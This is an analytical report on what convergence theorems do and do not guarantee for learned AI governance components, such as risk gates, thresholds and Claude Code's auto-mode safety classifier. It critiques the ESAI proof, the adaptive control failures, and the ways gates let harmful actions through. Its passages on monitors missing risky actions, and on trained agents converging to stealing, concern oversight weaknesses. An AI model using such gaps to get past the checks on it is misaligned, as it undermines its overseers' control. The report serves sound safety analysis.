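# What formal guarantees for learned AI governance components can certify beyond convergence

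## What a learned governance component is, and what convergence and safety each claim

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Developers often add a component that handles the agent's proposed actions before they take effect. A governance component is any part of an AI system that approves, blocks, scores or corrects what the rest of the system does. It is *learned* if data or feedback set its behaviour, before or during deployment.

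Papers on such components often contain a theorem about convergence, which says roughly that the component's internal numbers settle down as it receives more data. This does not prove safety, which concerns the whole deployed system, meaning the agent, its governance components, tools, users and surroundings as they interact. Applying a theorem about numbers inside one component to that system requires further assumptions, which a paper may or may not state.

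### Three components, and when they learn

In this report, "governance" means a layer that decides whether to allow, block, defer or escalate proposed behaviour, and how those decisions change over time. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses the word in this operational sense, though it often refers to laws and company policies. The paper's running example is a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients. A separate evaluator gives each draft a safety score and a measure of uncertainty. An enforcement layer then applies an explicit policy: it allows a draft with a safe score, blocks one with an unsafe score, and holds back any draft whose uncertainty is too high so that someone can check it.

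The evaluator's output is a risk score, the simplest kind of learned governance component. In this design the score comes from data, while the thresholds are configured and the enforcement policy is a written rule. Corrections arrive as signed, versioned updates, so the score stays fixed between releases. Other designs update the score after every observation.

An approval threshold is the cut-off at which a gate switches from allowing to blocking. A person often sets it once, but it can also be learned, moving up or down a little after each decision.

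A guardrail model reads a proposed action in context and returns a verdict. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people clicked "approve" without paying close attention. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses a guardrail model instead. Documentation quoted in Willison (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that a separate classifier model reviews the conversation before each action runs and blocks actions that go beyond the task or that hostile content seems to have prompted. By August 2026, auto mode was the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A guardrail model of this kind learns before deployment, and its weights then stay fixed until the developer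 retrains or replaces it.

What a theorem can be about depends on when the component learns. A frozen guardrail model has nothing to converge during deployment, so the useful question is how often it errs. If a score or threshold updates in service, each decision depends on a number that is still changing, and convergence theorems describe what that number converges to.

### The learning rule

Most of these theorems concern some version of one formula:

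new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observation − old estimate)

Suppose a risk estimate is 0.10 and the step size is 0.01. If a reviewer labels the next action harmful, an observation of 1, the estimate rises to 0.109. If the reviewer labels it harmless, an observation of 0, the estimate falls to 0.099. A fixed point is a value that the rule leaves unchanged on average. Here the fixed point is the true share of harmful actions, because the upward and downward moves cancel on average only at that value. If the step size at the n-th observation is 1/n, the formula computes the running average of all labels so far.

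The general theory, called stochastic approximation, begins with *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951). The paper gives a method for finding the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a chosen target, when the experimenter sees only noisy responses. Its own application, the bioassay, is close to a learned approval threshold. The experimenter picks a dose, learns only whether the subject responded, and looks for the dose at which a given share of subjects respond. The rule raises the dose after a non-response and lowers it after a response, in steps that shrink like 1/n.

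The same method can set the threshold of a gate that allows actions whose risk scores fall below it. Being allowed takes the place of the bioassay's "response", and the target share is 90%. The threshold drops by 0.1 of a step after each allowed action and rises by 0.9 of a step after each blocked one. By Robbins and Monro's theorem, it converges to the value that allows exactly 90% of actions. Whether the blocked 10% contains the harmful actions depends entirely on the score, and the theorem makes no assumption about how well the score measures harm.

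Convergence means that the component's internal numbers approach a fixed point, or a small region around it, as updates continue. The usual conditions for convergence fall into four groups.

- **Step sizes.** They must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. The infinite sum allows the estimate to travel any distance from a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise from shaking it forever. Steps of 1/n satisfy both; steps of 1/n² shrink too fast and can strand the estimate short of its target.
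- **Noise.** The errors in the observations must average zero given everything that came before, and their spread must be bounded. Robbins and Monro simply assumed bounded observations. The online chapter *Stochastic approximation* (2024) gives a weaker version in which the variance may grow with the squared distance from the target.
- **The fixed point.** There has to be only one, and the average update must pull towards it from everywhere.
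- **Stationarity.** The data must keep the same probability distribution over time. Some theorems allow data with memory, so long as the distribution settles.

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. *The case for and against fixed step-size* (Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2025) cites earlier work in which convergence holds, under mild assumptions, for some step sizes that shrink too slowly for their squares to have a finite sum.

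An urn illustrates what can happen without a unique fixed point. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. At each turn, three balls are drawn, each is put back, and a ball of the majority colour is added. The fraction of red balls follows the learning rule above with a step size of roughly 1/n, but the data now depend on the estimate. At 70% red, for example, the next ball added is red with probability 78%. *Stochastic approximation* analyses urns of this type and shows that the fraction tends to 0 or to 1 in every run. Every run converges, but luck in the early draws determines which limit it reaches. A governance component whose decisions shape the data it later learns from can behave the same way.

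### Constant steps

Many practitioners keep the step size fixed, which breaks the condition on squares, so the estimate never settles. According to Lauand and colleagues, for small enough steps the mean squared error ends up at a level proportional to the step size, so the estimate stays near the target. If 2% of labels are harmful, independently of one another, and the step size is 0.01, the estimate fluctuates around 0.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is half the rate being estimated.

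Constant steps can be worth the wobble because the world changes. Suppose a risk estimate has settled at 0.02 after 10,000 observations, and the true share of harmful actions then jumps to 10%. With steps of 1/n, the estimate needs about 6,000 more observations to reach 0.05, because old labels count as much as new ones. With a constant step of 0.01, it needs about 47. The step sizes that give the cleanest convergence theorem therefore also give the slowest reaction when stationarity fails. Lauand and colleagues favour constant steps in some optimisation problems and vanishing steps in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), where constant steps typically leave a systematic error that averaging does not remove.

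### Safety as a claim about histories

Computer science has had an exact definition of safety for four decades. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) calls each sequence a history and requires every history of the program to lie in the set, so a single history outside the set violates the property.

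A safety property prohibits some bad thing. Formally, any history that violates the property has some finite beginning after which every possible continuation violates it too, so there is an identifiable moment at which things went wrong. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a history has some continuation that satisfies the property.

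On this definition convergence is a liveness property. Whatever the first million estimates were, let all later ones equal the fixed point and the sequence converges. No finite log can therefore contradict a claim of convergence, and that includes a log full of harmful actions. (A bound on the *rate* of convergence, say that after n steps the error exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 5%, does have consequences at a definite time. It is still a claim about the estimate.)

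Safety and liveness also need different kinds of proof. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Liveness proofs rest on well-foundedness, roughly a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing has happened. Many convergence proofs resemble liveness proofs, since they show that a measure of distance from the fixed point shrinks on average. Such a proof gives no invariant for the agent's actions.

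Alpern and Schneider's definition contains no probabilities, but describing a learned component that sometimes errs requires them. Here, a safety property is a statement that certain bad events never happen, or happen with at most a stated probability, over a stated period. A safety guarantee is a proof that a safety property holds whenever the listed assumptions hold. Claims of three widely different strengths are in common use.

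"Never" means that no possible history contains the bad event. "With probability at most p over N steps" means that the histories of length N with at least one bad event have total probability p or less. For a fixed p, this second guarantee gets harder to meet as N grows. If each step independently carries a 2% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action passes 50% by step 35 and reaches 87% by step 100. To keep that chance under 1% over 10,000 steps, the chance per step can be no more than about one in a million.

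A guarantee that holds "in the long-run average" is much weaker. It bounds the fraction of failures over a long history but doesn't constrain any single step. A 2% bound over 10,000 steps allows 200 failures in a row. If the bound applies only in the limit, it has the same logical form as a convergence claim, so no finite run of failures can refute it.

### A gate that converges and approves everything

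For example, a gate might decide whether a coding agent may delete a directory. Most requests clear out temporary files, but in 2% of them the directory holds the only copy of somebody's work. The gate receives only the command and the directory's name, which don't distinguish the two kinds of request. After each request, allowed or blocked, a reviewer labels it harmful or harmless, and the gate updates a single risk estimate with step size 1/n. The gate blocks requests whenever the estimate is above 0.05.

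All the conditions for convergence hold. The labels are 0 or 1, so the noise is bounded; the step sizes are standard; the mix of requests never changes; and the only fixed point is 0.02. The estimate therefore converges to 0.02 with probability 1. Once it has settled, the gate approves every request, because 0.02 is below the 0.05 threshold. Ten thousand requests then lead to roughly 200 harmful actions, give or take 14. The false-allow rate, the probability that the gate lets through an action it should have blocked, is 100% even though the convergence proof is correct.

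More data will not help, because the estimate is already right. Of the requests that the gate scores at 0.02, 2% are harmful. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. At 0.01 the gate blocks all 10,000 requests, including 9,800 harmless ones, and no threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones with the same score. The gate needs information that distinguishes them. If it could check for a backup, and kept separate estimates for directories with and without one, the same rule would converge to 0 for those with a backup and 1 for those without. The convergence theorem that covers the original gate would cover this one too, but here the same threshold would stop every harmful deletion once the estimates had settled.

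Whoever chose 0.05 accepted a risk of up to 5% per action, so one can fairly say that nothing has gone wrong here. Accepting that risk may be the right policy for minor, reversible mistakes. The gate satisfies "in the long run, at most 5% of approved actions are harmful", but it almost certainly fails "no harmful action in 10,000 requests", since the chance of a clean run is around 10⁻⁸⁸. The convergence theorem cannot determine which of these the operator needed. A full guarantee for this gate would require specifying the bad event, the period and the tolerated probability before considering any learning rule.

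Deployed guardrail models face a similar problem. Claude Code's classifier does not receive tool results, so that malicious text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can let risky actions through when the context is ambiguous, and still recommends running the agent in a sandbox.

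Three questions apply to any theorem about a learned governance component. The first is what exactly the theorem establishes, which could be a property of an internal number, a single decision, or whole histories. The second is which assumptions it needs and whether a real deployment would meet them. The third is what follows for the deployed system, given the threshold in use and everything the component cannot observe.

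## A convergent memory for predicted harm: the ESAI proposal

Some proposals put the governance component inside the agent instead of at a gate. Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence (ESAI) does this for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. Each agent carries a vector, a list of numbers meant to track the harm its behaviour causes to others. A penalty computed from this vector steers what the agent learns, so the component scores and corrects behaviour but never blocks an action. ESAI includes a theorem that one of its parts, a memory, converges.

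The framework dates from December 2025, when it was conceptual academic coursework with theorems but no experiments. A later version, *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rathva and Mishra, 2026), adds one small experiment and omits the full convergence proof, but keeps the same memory rule and the same claim about it.

### From predicted harm to a penalty

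The vector is called the internal alignment embedding, written E. At each step, E keeps 90% of its old value by default. A small neural network adds an update computed from the agent's observation, action and reward, and E also mixes with the vectors of neighbouring agents. The length of E represents the amount of predicted harm, so a vector of zeros means that the agent predicts none.

To compute the penalty, ESAI first uses a forecast network to predict E after each available action. It then averages these predictions into a reference vector, giving more weight to actions whose predicted vectors are short. If two actions have predicted lengths of 1 and 3, and the temperature setting is 1, the weights are 88% and 12%. The "alignment regret" is the squared distance between this reference and the vector that actually results, plus a term for the length of the neighbours' vectors. Training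 subtracts the regret, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's reward.

The forecast network also uses a memory matrix, H, which has a row for each component of E and a column for each component of the observation, z. Each entry records how strongly that pair of components has tended to be large at the same time. The memory is called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between things that are active together. If some component of E rises whenever another agent is visibly in distress, the matching entry grows, and the forecast network can use it to predict harm in similar situations.

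### The memory and its fixed point

The update is

H(t+1) = (1 − δ)H(t) + η(E(t) ⊗ z(t))

where E ⊗ z, the outer product, is the table of every component of E multiplied by every component of z. The decay rate δ is 0.02 by default, so the memory fades by 2% per step and an old observation loses half its weight in about 34 steps. The writing strength η is 0.001.

Rearranging the formula gives

H(t+1) = H(t) + δ[(η/δ)(E(t) ⊗ z(t)) − H(t)]

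which is the general learning rule from the previous section with a constant step size δ and with (η/δ)(E ⊗ z) as the observation. The average change is zero when H equals

H* = (η/δ) × the mean of E ⊗ z

so the fixed point is a scaled table of average co-occurrences. Since the step size is constant, one would expect H to approach H* and then keep wobbling around it. The theorem claims more than that.

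### The convergence proof

Appendix E of the December version assumes that E and z form an ergodic process with a stationary distribution, so averages over one long history match averages under a single fixed distribution. It also assumes that the mean squared lengths of E and z stay below C_E² and C_z², and that δ exceeds ηC_E C_z. According to the theorem, the mean squared distance between H and H* then goes to zero exponentially fast.

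The proof follows the error Δ = H − H*. Subtracting the fixed point from the update gives

Δ(t+1) = (1 − δ)Δ(t) + ηξ(t)

where ξ is the deviation of E ⊗ z from its mean. The noise ξ averages zero, so the average error shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 228 steps. This part is sound if the data are stationary from the start.

A zero average error can still hide large errors in both directions, so the proof turns to the squared error. Squaring the right-hand side produces a decayed copy of the old squared error, a cross term between Δ and ξ, and the squared noise. The proof sets the average of the cross term to zero and bounds the squared noise by C², where C = C_E C_z. This leaves

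mean squared error at t+1 ≤ (1 − δ)² × (mean squared error at t) + η²C²

Repeating this step brings the bound to η²C²/(δ(2 − δ)) rather than zero, because at that level the noise added at each step balances the decay. The appendix derives this floor itself, and the last bound in its proof contains a term that does not shrink with time. The proof therefore contradicts the statement it is supposed to establish. At most, it shows that H reaches a region around H* and keeps fluctuating there.

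How much this matters depends on how large the fluctuations are compared with H*. Suppose E and z are single numbers, both equal to 10 in a random 1% of steps and both 0 otherwise, as might happen if a rare harmful event appears in both the observation and the prediction. Their product then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10. With the default settings, the fixed point is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. The typical error is 0.001 × 10/√(0.02 × 1.98), which is also about 0.05, so the memory is typically off by as much as the fixed point itself. Each event raises H by 0.1, twice the fixed point, and 87% of that increase decays over 100 steps without another event. This example satisfies all three of the theorem's assumptions, but the squared error never goes to zero.

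Changing η doesn't reduce the relative error, because it scales the fixed point and the error equally. Only a smaller δ reduces it. To bring the relative error down to 10% in this example, δ would have to be about 0.0002, which lengthens the memory from roughly 50 steps to 5,000 and makes it correspondingly slower to respond to a change in the environment.

The proof has other errors, some much larger than others. After deriving the floor, the appendix replaces δ(2 − δ) in the denominator with 2δ and treats the result as an upper bound. Because 2δ is larger, this makes the fraction smaller, so the inequality is reversed. At δ = 0.02 the discrepancy is only 1%, and replacing δ(2 − δ) with δ would give a valid but looser bound.

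The bound on the noise is a bigger problem, because it assumes that the mean of the product ‖E‖²‖z‖² is no larger than the product of the two means. That is true if E and z are independent, but H is meant to record how they vary together. In the example above, E² and z² each have a mean of 1, so the proof bounds the noise variance by 1, but the true variance is 99. The proof's floor would put the typical error at 0.005, a tenth of its actual size.

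The proof sets the cross term to zero "under ergodicity", but ergodicity concerns long-run averages and does not make the noise at one step independent of the noise at the step before. An environment can alternate between long calm spells and long harmful ones and still be ergodic, and H would then follow each spell. ESAI builds in some dependence, since E keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. If the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, fading geometrically with distance, the variance of H would be about 16 times its value under independence. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, the typical error would be about 0.2, or four times the fixed point.

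The theorem can be corrected by assuming that the noise has a finite variance σ² and is uncorrelated between steps. The average error then goes to zero, and the mean squared error settles at η²σ²/(δ(2 − δ)). Averaging H over its whole history would give an estimate that converges to H*, and ergodicity is enough for that. With either change, the theorem would still be about the contents of a memory.

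### The condition on the decay rate

The December version says that the length of E is typically up to 5 and the length of z up to 10. At those upper values, the theorem's condition requires δ to be above 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so the default of 0.02 doesn't meet it. The paper acknowledges this, explains that the lower value allows a longer memory, and advises developers to monitor H for instability.

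H(t) enters the update only through the factor 1 − δ, so any δ between 0 and 1 makes old errors shrink, and the condition has little to do with stability. If E and z never exceed those lengths and H starts at zero, the length of H never exceeds 2.5, because at 2.5 the decay removes 0.05 and the new product adds at most 0.05. The condition only ensures that this ceiling is below 1. Raising δ to 0.05 to satisfy it would make the memory noisier relative to its contents. In the rare-event example, the typical error would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 times the fixed point.

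The strongest statement available about H is that it never exceeds 2.5. This bound is an invariant in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and it holds for every possible history without assuming stationarity or independence. It also meets the formal definition of a safety property if the bad event is "H grows too large", but the size of H does not itself harm or protect anyone outside the program.

### What bounded numbers leave open

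ESAI has a similar result for the embedding. Proposition 1 states that E stays bounded if the inputs are bounded, the network that writes to E responds smoothly to them, and the part of E that carries over between steps shrinks. The remark immediately after it, headed "Boundedness Does Not Imply Alignment", describes bounded embeddings as necessary but not sufficient for aligned behaviour. It leaves open whether the agents ever reach an outcome that is good for the group. Rathva and Mishra repeat the point in the 2026 version.

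Boundedness can hold even if E carries no information about harm. Suppose the network that writes to E always outputs zero. E then decays to zero, and so does H, whose fixed point is now zero. The forecast network learns to predict zero for every action, so the alignment regret is zero whatever the agent does. ESAI's definition excludes such an agent, because the definition requires training to make E forecast outcomes relevant to alignment. But none of the losses that Rathva and Mishra write out compares E with a measure of harm, and both stability results would still hold for this agent.

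Training E properly would require a harm signal, and Rathva and Mishra assume that one exists. Their Assumption 1 is that harm is measurable, bounded, defined independently of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and observable from the change that an action produces. They state that ESAI does not learn what counts as harm. The assumption is reasonable in a gridworld where one agent takes another's food, but much less so for the directory deletions in the previous section. The owner of the lost work may not notice for weeks, and until then the step that caused the loss looks harmless.

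The theorem also treats E and z as external data, but in ESAI they depend partly on H. The memory shapes the forecasts, which shape the penalty, which shapes the policy. The policy then determines which situations the agent encounters, and so which pairs of E and z enter the memory. While the policy is still learning, there is no single stationary distribution, and H* shifts as H moves toward it. Once learning stops, a stationary distribution may exist, but it depends on the agent's final policy. If that policy is harmful, the memory would still settle around the H* that corresponds to it.

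The December version discusses one part of this loop. The forecast network could learn to predict what the policy will do instead of what harm will result, which would make the penalty useless. The paper proposes computing the penalty from a slow-moving copy of the network that keeps 99.5% of its old weights at each update. Slowing one part of a loop this way is common and often effective in reinforcement learning, but ESAI includes no proof that the whole loop converges, or that it would converge to anything desirable.

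The most direct gap is that H does not affect the deployed agent's actions. In the published algorithm, the agent chooses each action using a policy that receives the observation reweighted by E. H feeds only the forecast network, and the forecasts affect only the penalty used in training. Once the weights are frozen, deleting H would not change what the agent does, so even a perfect theorem about H would not restrict the agent's actions. The December version lists two ideas for future work that would restrict them: a monitor that stops the agent when E passes a threshold, and a proven limit on the probability of a harmful event. The monitor would be useful only to the extent that E tracks real harm.

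### Convergence to stealing and to helping

Rathva and Mishra trained agents in an environment called Moral Temptation, where an agent can help its neighbours for a reward of 1 or steal for a reward of 5. They varied the penalty weight λ and measured how often each agent chose to help. They also measured the entropy of each agent's policy, which is near 0 when the agent nearly always makes the same choice and 0.69 when it is equally likely to help or steal. The table gives some of their results.

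| Penalty weight λ | Helpful choices | Reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 473 | 0.091 |
| 0.078 | 5.0% | 480 | 0.004 |
| 0.08 | 58.7% | 265 | 0.672 |
| 0.085 | 100% | 96 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 100% | 96 | 0.008 |

The agents at λ = 0.078 and λ = 0.085 converged equally firmly by the entropy measure, but one settled on stealing and the other on helping. Rathva and Mishra describe both as stable convergence, so someone told only that training had converged could not tell which strategy the agent had learned. They interpret the high entropy at λ = 0.08 as oscillation between the two strategies, although a policy that had settled on a steady mixture would have the same entropy.

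The results are preliminary, and Rathva and Mishra list most of the limitations themselves. They ran each condition with only one or two random seeds, so the sharp threshold could be partly due to chance. They did not remove ESAI's parts one at a time to see which ones matter. They also did not test the obvious simpler method of subtracting the harm signal directly from the reward, which their own assumption makes possible. An agent trained without any penalty helped 6.5% of the time, and one trained with a standard constrained method helped 0.35% of the time, but neither comparison shows that the embedding or the memory produced the helpful behaviour.

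The location of the threshold is also hard to explain from the published numbers. Rathva and Mishra report an alignment regret of 3.63 for stealing and about 0 for helping. With λ at 0.085, the penalty per theft is about 0.3, or 1.1 if the 3.63 must still be squared. Both are well below the extra reward of 4 for stealing rather than helping. Either the regret was much larger during training, or the rewards were on a different scale, or something else in the system accounts for the threshold.

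### Convergence rates for governance strategies

Some papers report a speed of convergence as a property of governance itself. *Governance- and Security-by-Design* (Joshi and Shukla), a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), gives convergence rates "ranging from 0.33 to 1.29 across different governance strategies". The same range appears earlier in *A Stochastic Differential Equation Framework for Multi-Objective LLM Interactions* (Shukla and Joshi, 2025), where it describes 400 sessions in which a language model repeatedly revised code. The strategies emphasise efficiency, security, new features, or a balance of all three.

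The model treats the code's security, efficiency and functionality as three numbers that drift over time and receive random shocks. Near an equilibrium, a matrix approximates the drift, and the reported rate is the largest absolute value among that matrix's eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is −0.33, a disturbance in the corresponding direction halves every 2.1 units of the model's time; at −1.29 it halves every 0.54 units. The rate therefore measures how quickly the three numbers return to an equilibrium, not how secure the code is once they get there. It also overstates how quickly the whole system settles, because it describes the fastest direction, and the slowest one determines the total time.

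A higher convergence rate does not mean better governance in these results. The highest rate, 1.29, belongs to the feature-focused strategy, which Joshi and Shukla rate worst. They report that it drifts towards extreme trade-offs and reaches 50% Pareto efficiency, against more than 95% for balanced strategies. The strategy they prefer has a rate of 0.15, which is below the range they quote. They also label the feature-focused strategy's eigenvalues "near-zero", which indicates slow convergence under their classification, and its published drift formula has a positive coefficient of 0.9 for functionality, which would push functionality away from equilibrium. Joshi and Shukla separately report 40% fewer safety incidents than with conventional monitoring across three industry deployments of a system with built-in governance agents. That figure is about harm and was not derived from the convergence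 rates.

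## Convergence without safety and safety without convergence in adaptive systems

Adaptive control is a better test of how useful convergence theorems are than ESAI's memory, which rests on a flawed proof and one small experiment. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs a machine such as an aircraft or a motor. Around 1980, several groups published sound proofs that such controllers converge, but simulations then showed the same controllers becoming unstable under ordinary conditions. Research on multi-agent learning provides the opposite case, a proof that learning stays within chosen limits even if it never converges.

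### What the proofs of about 1980 showed

Control engineers call the machine the plant. A simple controller sets the plant's input u by multiplying the measured output y and the command r by two numbers, the gains, and adding the results:

u = k_y × y + k_r × r

If nobody knows the plant well enough to choose the gains, the controller can learn them. In model reference adaptive control, the engineer writes down a reference model, which responds to commands the way the plant should. The error e is the measured output minus the reference model's output, and the gains change at the rates

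dk_y/dt = −e × y and dk_r/dt = −e × r

Suppose the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, and the reference model settles at the commanded value three times as fast as the plant would on its own. The correct gains are then k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The proof combines the error and the distance of each gain from its correct value in one quantity:

V = e² + 2(k_y + 1)² + 2(k_r − 1.5)²

Under the update rules, V changes at the rate −6e², so it never rises, and the error and the gains stay bounded. V is also never negative, so the integral of the squared error over all time is finite, and if the command is bounded, the error converges to zero. With starting gains of −0.65 and 1.14 and no initial error, V starts at about 0.50, so k_y always stays between −1.5 and −0.5.

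This is the kind of invariant that safety proofs need. But an engineer cannot compute the bound in advance, because it depends on the correct gains, and adaptation is used when those are unknown. If the plant is unstable on its own, the output can grow large before it converges. For example, let dy/dt = 10y + u, with u = −k × y and dk/dt = y², and start from y = 1 and k = 0. The quantity y² + (k − 10)² stays at 101 throughout, so the output climbs to about 10 before it falls to zero and k settles near 20. Every assumption holds and the output converges, but a machine that breaks at an output of 5 would break during the climb.

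The gains themselves need not reach their correct values. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, showed that the frequencies in the command determine whether they do.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, explain that the general proofs assumed the engineer knows the plant's exact relative degree and an upper limit on its order. The relative degree is roughly the number of times the output must be differentiated before the input appears in the formula. Knowing it lets the designer keep the response relevant to adaptation from lagging by more than 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, at any frequency. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small neglected delays are enough to destroy this property. An earlier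 version of the counterexample paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), adds that the theories left out unmodeled fast dynamics and persistent disturbances, which are present in every physical system.

### The counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant with the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

A transfer function describes how a system responds to inputs of each frequency. The first factor is the simple plant from the previous example, the only part the controller's designer knows about. The second factor is the fast part left out of the model. Its transients die away with a time constant of 1/15 of a second, compared with one second for the first factor, and it passes slow signals almost unchanged. The fast part raises the relative degree from 1 to 3, even though leaving it out would look harmless in most tests.

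It also limits how large the gains can safely be. With fixed gains, the modelled plant is stable for every negative k_y, but the full plant becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. All the runs below started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, well inside the stable range.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
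| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable after a long drift of k_y |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | unstable after a long drift of k_y |

In the last run, the command is zero, so the reference model's output is also zero, the error equals the measured output, and dk_y/dt = −y². The gain k_y can therefore only decrease. When the gains change slowly, the measured output is close to 3/(1 − 2k_y), which is never zero, so k_y passes its correct value of −1 early on and keeps decreasing. By this approximation, it reaches −17 after about 800 seconds, which fits a published plot that runs to 1,120 seconds.

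During the drift, the error shrinks from about 1.3 at the starting gain to under 0.09 just before the loop becomes unstable. An operator watching only the error would see the controller improve for more than ten minutes and then fail.

A smaller disturbance delays the failure but does not prevent it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability grows with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains at the output. By the same approximation, a constant disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to cause instability, so the problem would not show up in an afternoon of testing. Oscillating disturbances cause drift for a similar reason. The same oscillation appears in both y and e, and their product generally has a non-zero average, which accumulates through the update rule. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried.

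The runs at 16.1 radians per second failed differently. At that frequency the full plant's output lags its input by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the two move in opposite directions. Adaptation then amplifies the oscillation it should reduce. In the run with the oscillating command, the loop became unstable while the gains were still well inside the range that would keep it stable if they stopped changing. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, and an oscillating command at that frequency did no visible damage.

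These results are consistent with the convergence theorem. If a disturbance d enters the measured output of the modelled plant, the rate of change of V becomes −6e² + 2e(d + dd/dt). For a constant disturbance of 3, V rises whenever the error is between 0 and 1, as it is for nearly all of the last run. The disturbance increases the magnitude of the gain, and the unmodelled fast dynamics make the loop unstable when the gain is large. Instability in that run required both, because the modelled plant is stable at any negative gain, and without a disturbance the controller would have had no error to respond to.

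In the 1983 version, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered "serious practical alternatives" to other methods of control. By 1985 they were willing to accept them where something else guaranteed stability, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. This arrangement is similar to a modern safety filter.

### Åström's reply and the repairs

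In *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, which the journal printed alongside the original, Åström (1985) accepted the simulations but thought the explanation missed part of the problem. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one gain, and the controller was adjusting two. In this plant, every pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the right steady output, so k_y = −17 and k_r = 17.5 fit a constant command as well as k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 do. Disturbances can then push the gains along this line without producing an error that would pull them back.

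Åström's remedy is *persistent excitation*, a command varied enough to determine all the gains. A sinusoidal command is enough for two gains, but it must be slow enough to avoid exciting the fast dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbance. If the designer does not control the command, the controller can monitor how informative the command is, and add small test signals or switch adaptation off when it is not informative enough. Åström summarized this as a rule against fitting a model to bad data.

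Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps but warned that the disturbance it allows the system to tolerate "may be extremely small". They also observed that the command at 16.1 radians per second, the one that made the loop unstable, counts as exciting by the usual measure. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) derived a lower bound on how badly a wide class of estimation algorithms can perform when excitation is insufficient and the system is perturbed.

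Other repairs change the update rule. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) identified parameter drift as one of five instability mechanisms, and three standard modifications address it. The run with the constant disturbance of 3 shows what each modification assumes.

**A dead zone** stops adaptation when the error is small. If d + dd/dt never exceeds D in size, the formula for V shows that V can rise only while the error is smaller than D/3, so the controller freezes the gains below that threshold. With D = 3, adaptation stops at an error of 1, which happens to leave k_y at its correct value of −1. The engineer has to know D to set the width. If the dead zone covered only errors below 0.05, the gain would keep moving until it reached −29.5, and the loop would fail on the way. Even a dead zone that is wide enough leaves a permanent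 error.

**Leakage** pulls the gains back towards zero, as the 2% decay does in ESAI's memory. The update becomes dk_y/dt = −e × y − σ × k_y. With σ = 0.01, k_y stops drifting at about −5.8, but with σ = 0.0001 the balance point is near −28, outside the stable range. The right σ depends on the size of the disturbance and on the gain at which the plant becomes unstable. Leakage also moves the gains when there is no disturbance, so the error generally no longer converges to zero, even under ideal conditions.

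**Projection** keeps the gains inside a fixed bounded set. If the controller clips k_y at −10, the gain stops there. The engineer must know a set that contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones, but here the point at which gains become dangerous depends on dynamics missing from the model. Bounding the gains is also only part of a stability proof, because the loop can fail while the gains are changing, even if it would be stable with each gain held fixed. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smooth form of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full internal state can be measured.

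*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as one of several failures that the field has learned to explain and avoid. That seems fair, but two of the repairs, dead zones and leakage, keep the gains bounded by giving up convergence to zero error.

### Trapping regions

Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, do without convergence from the start. They consider several agents that learn at the same time, each changing its own strategy in response to the others. Such learning can cycle for ever or behave chaotically, even when each agent's rule would converge if it were alone. They collect all the agents' parameters in one list, x, and write the joint learning rule as

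x(t+1) = x(t) + γF(x(t))

where γ is the step size and F gives the direction and speed of learning at each point. A trapping region T is a closed, bounded set of parameter values with the property that one learning step from any point of T lands strictly inside T. If learning starts in T, the first step therefore ends in T, and so does the second, and so on without end. The argument never mentions a fixed point, so it works equally well for a sequence that goes round in circles.

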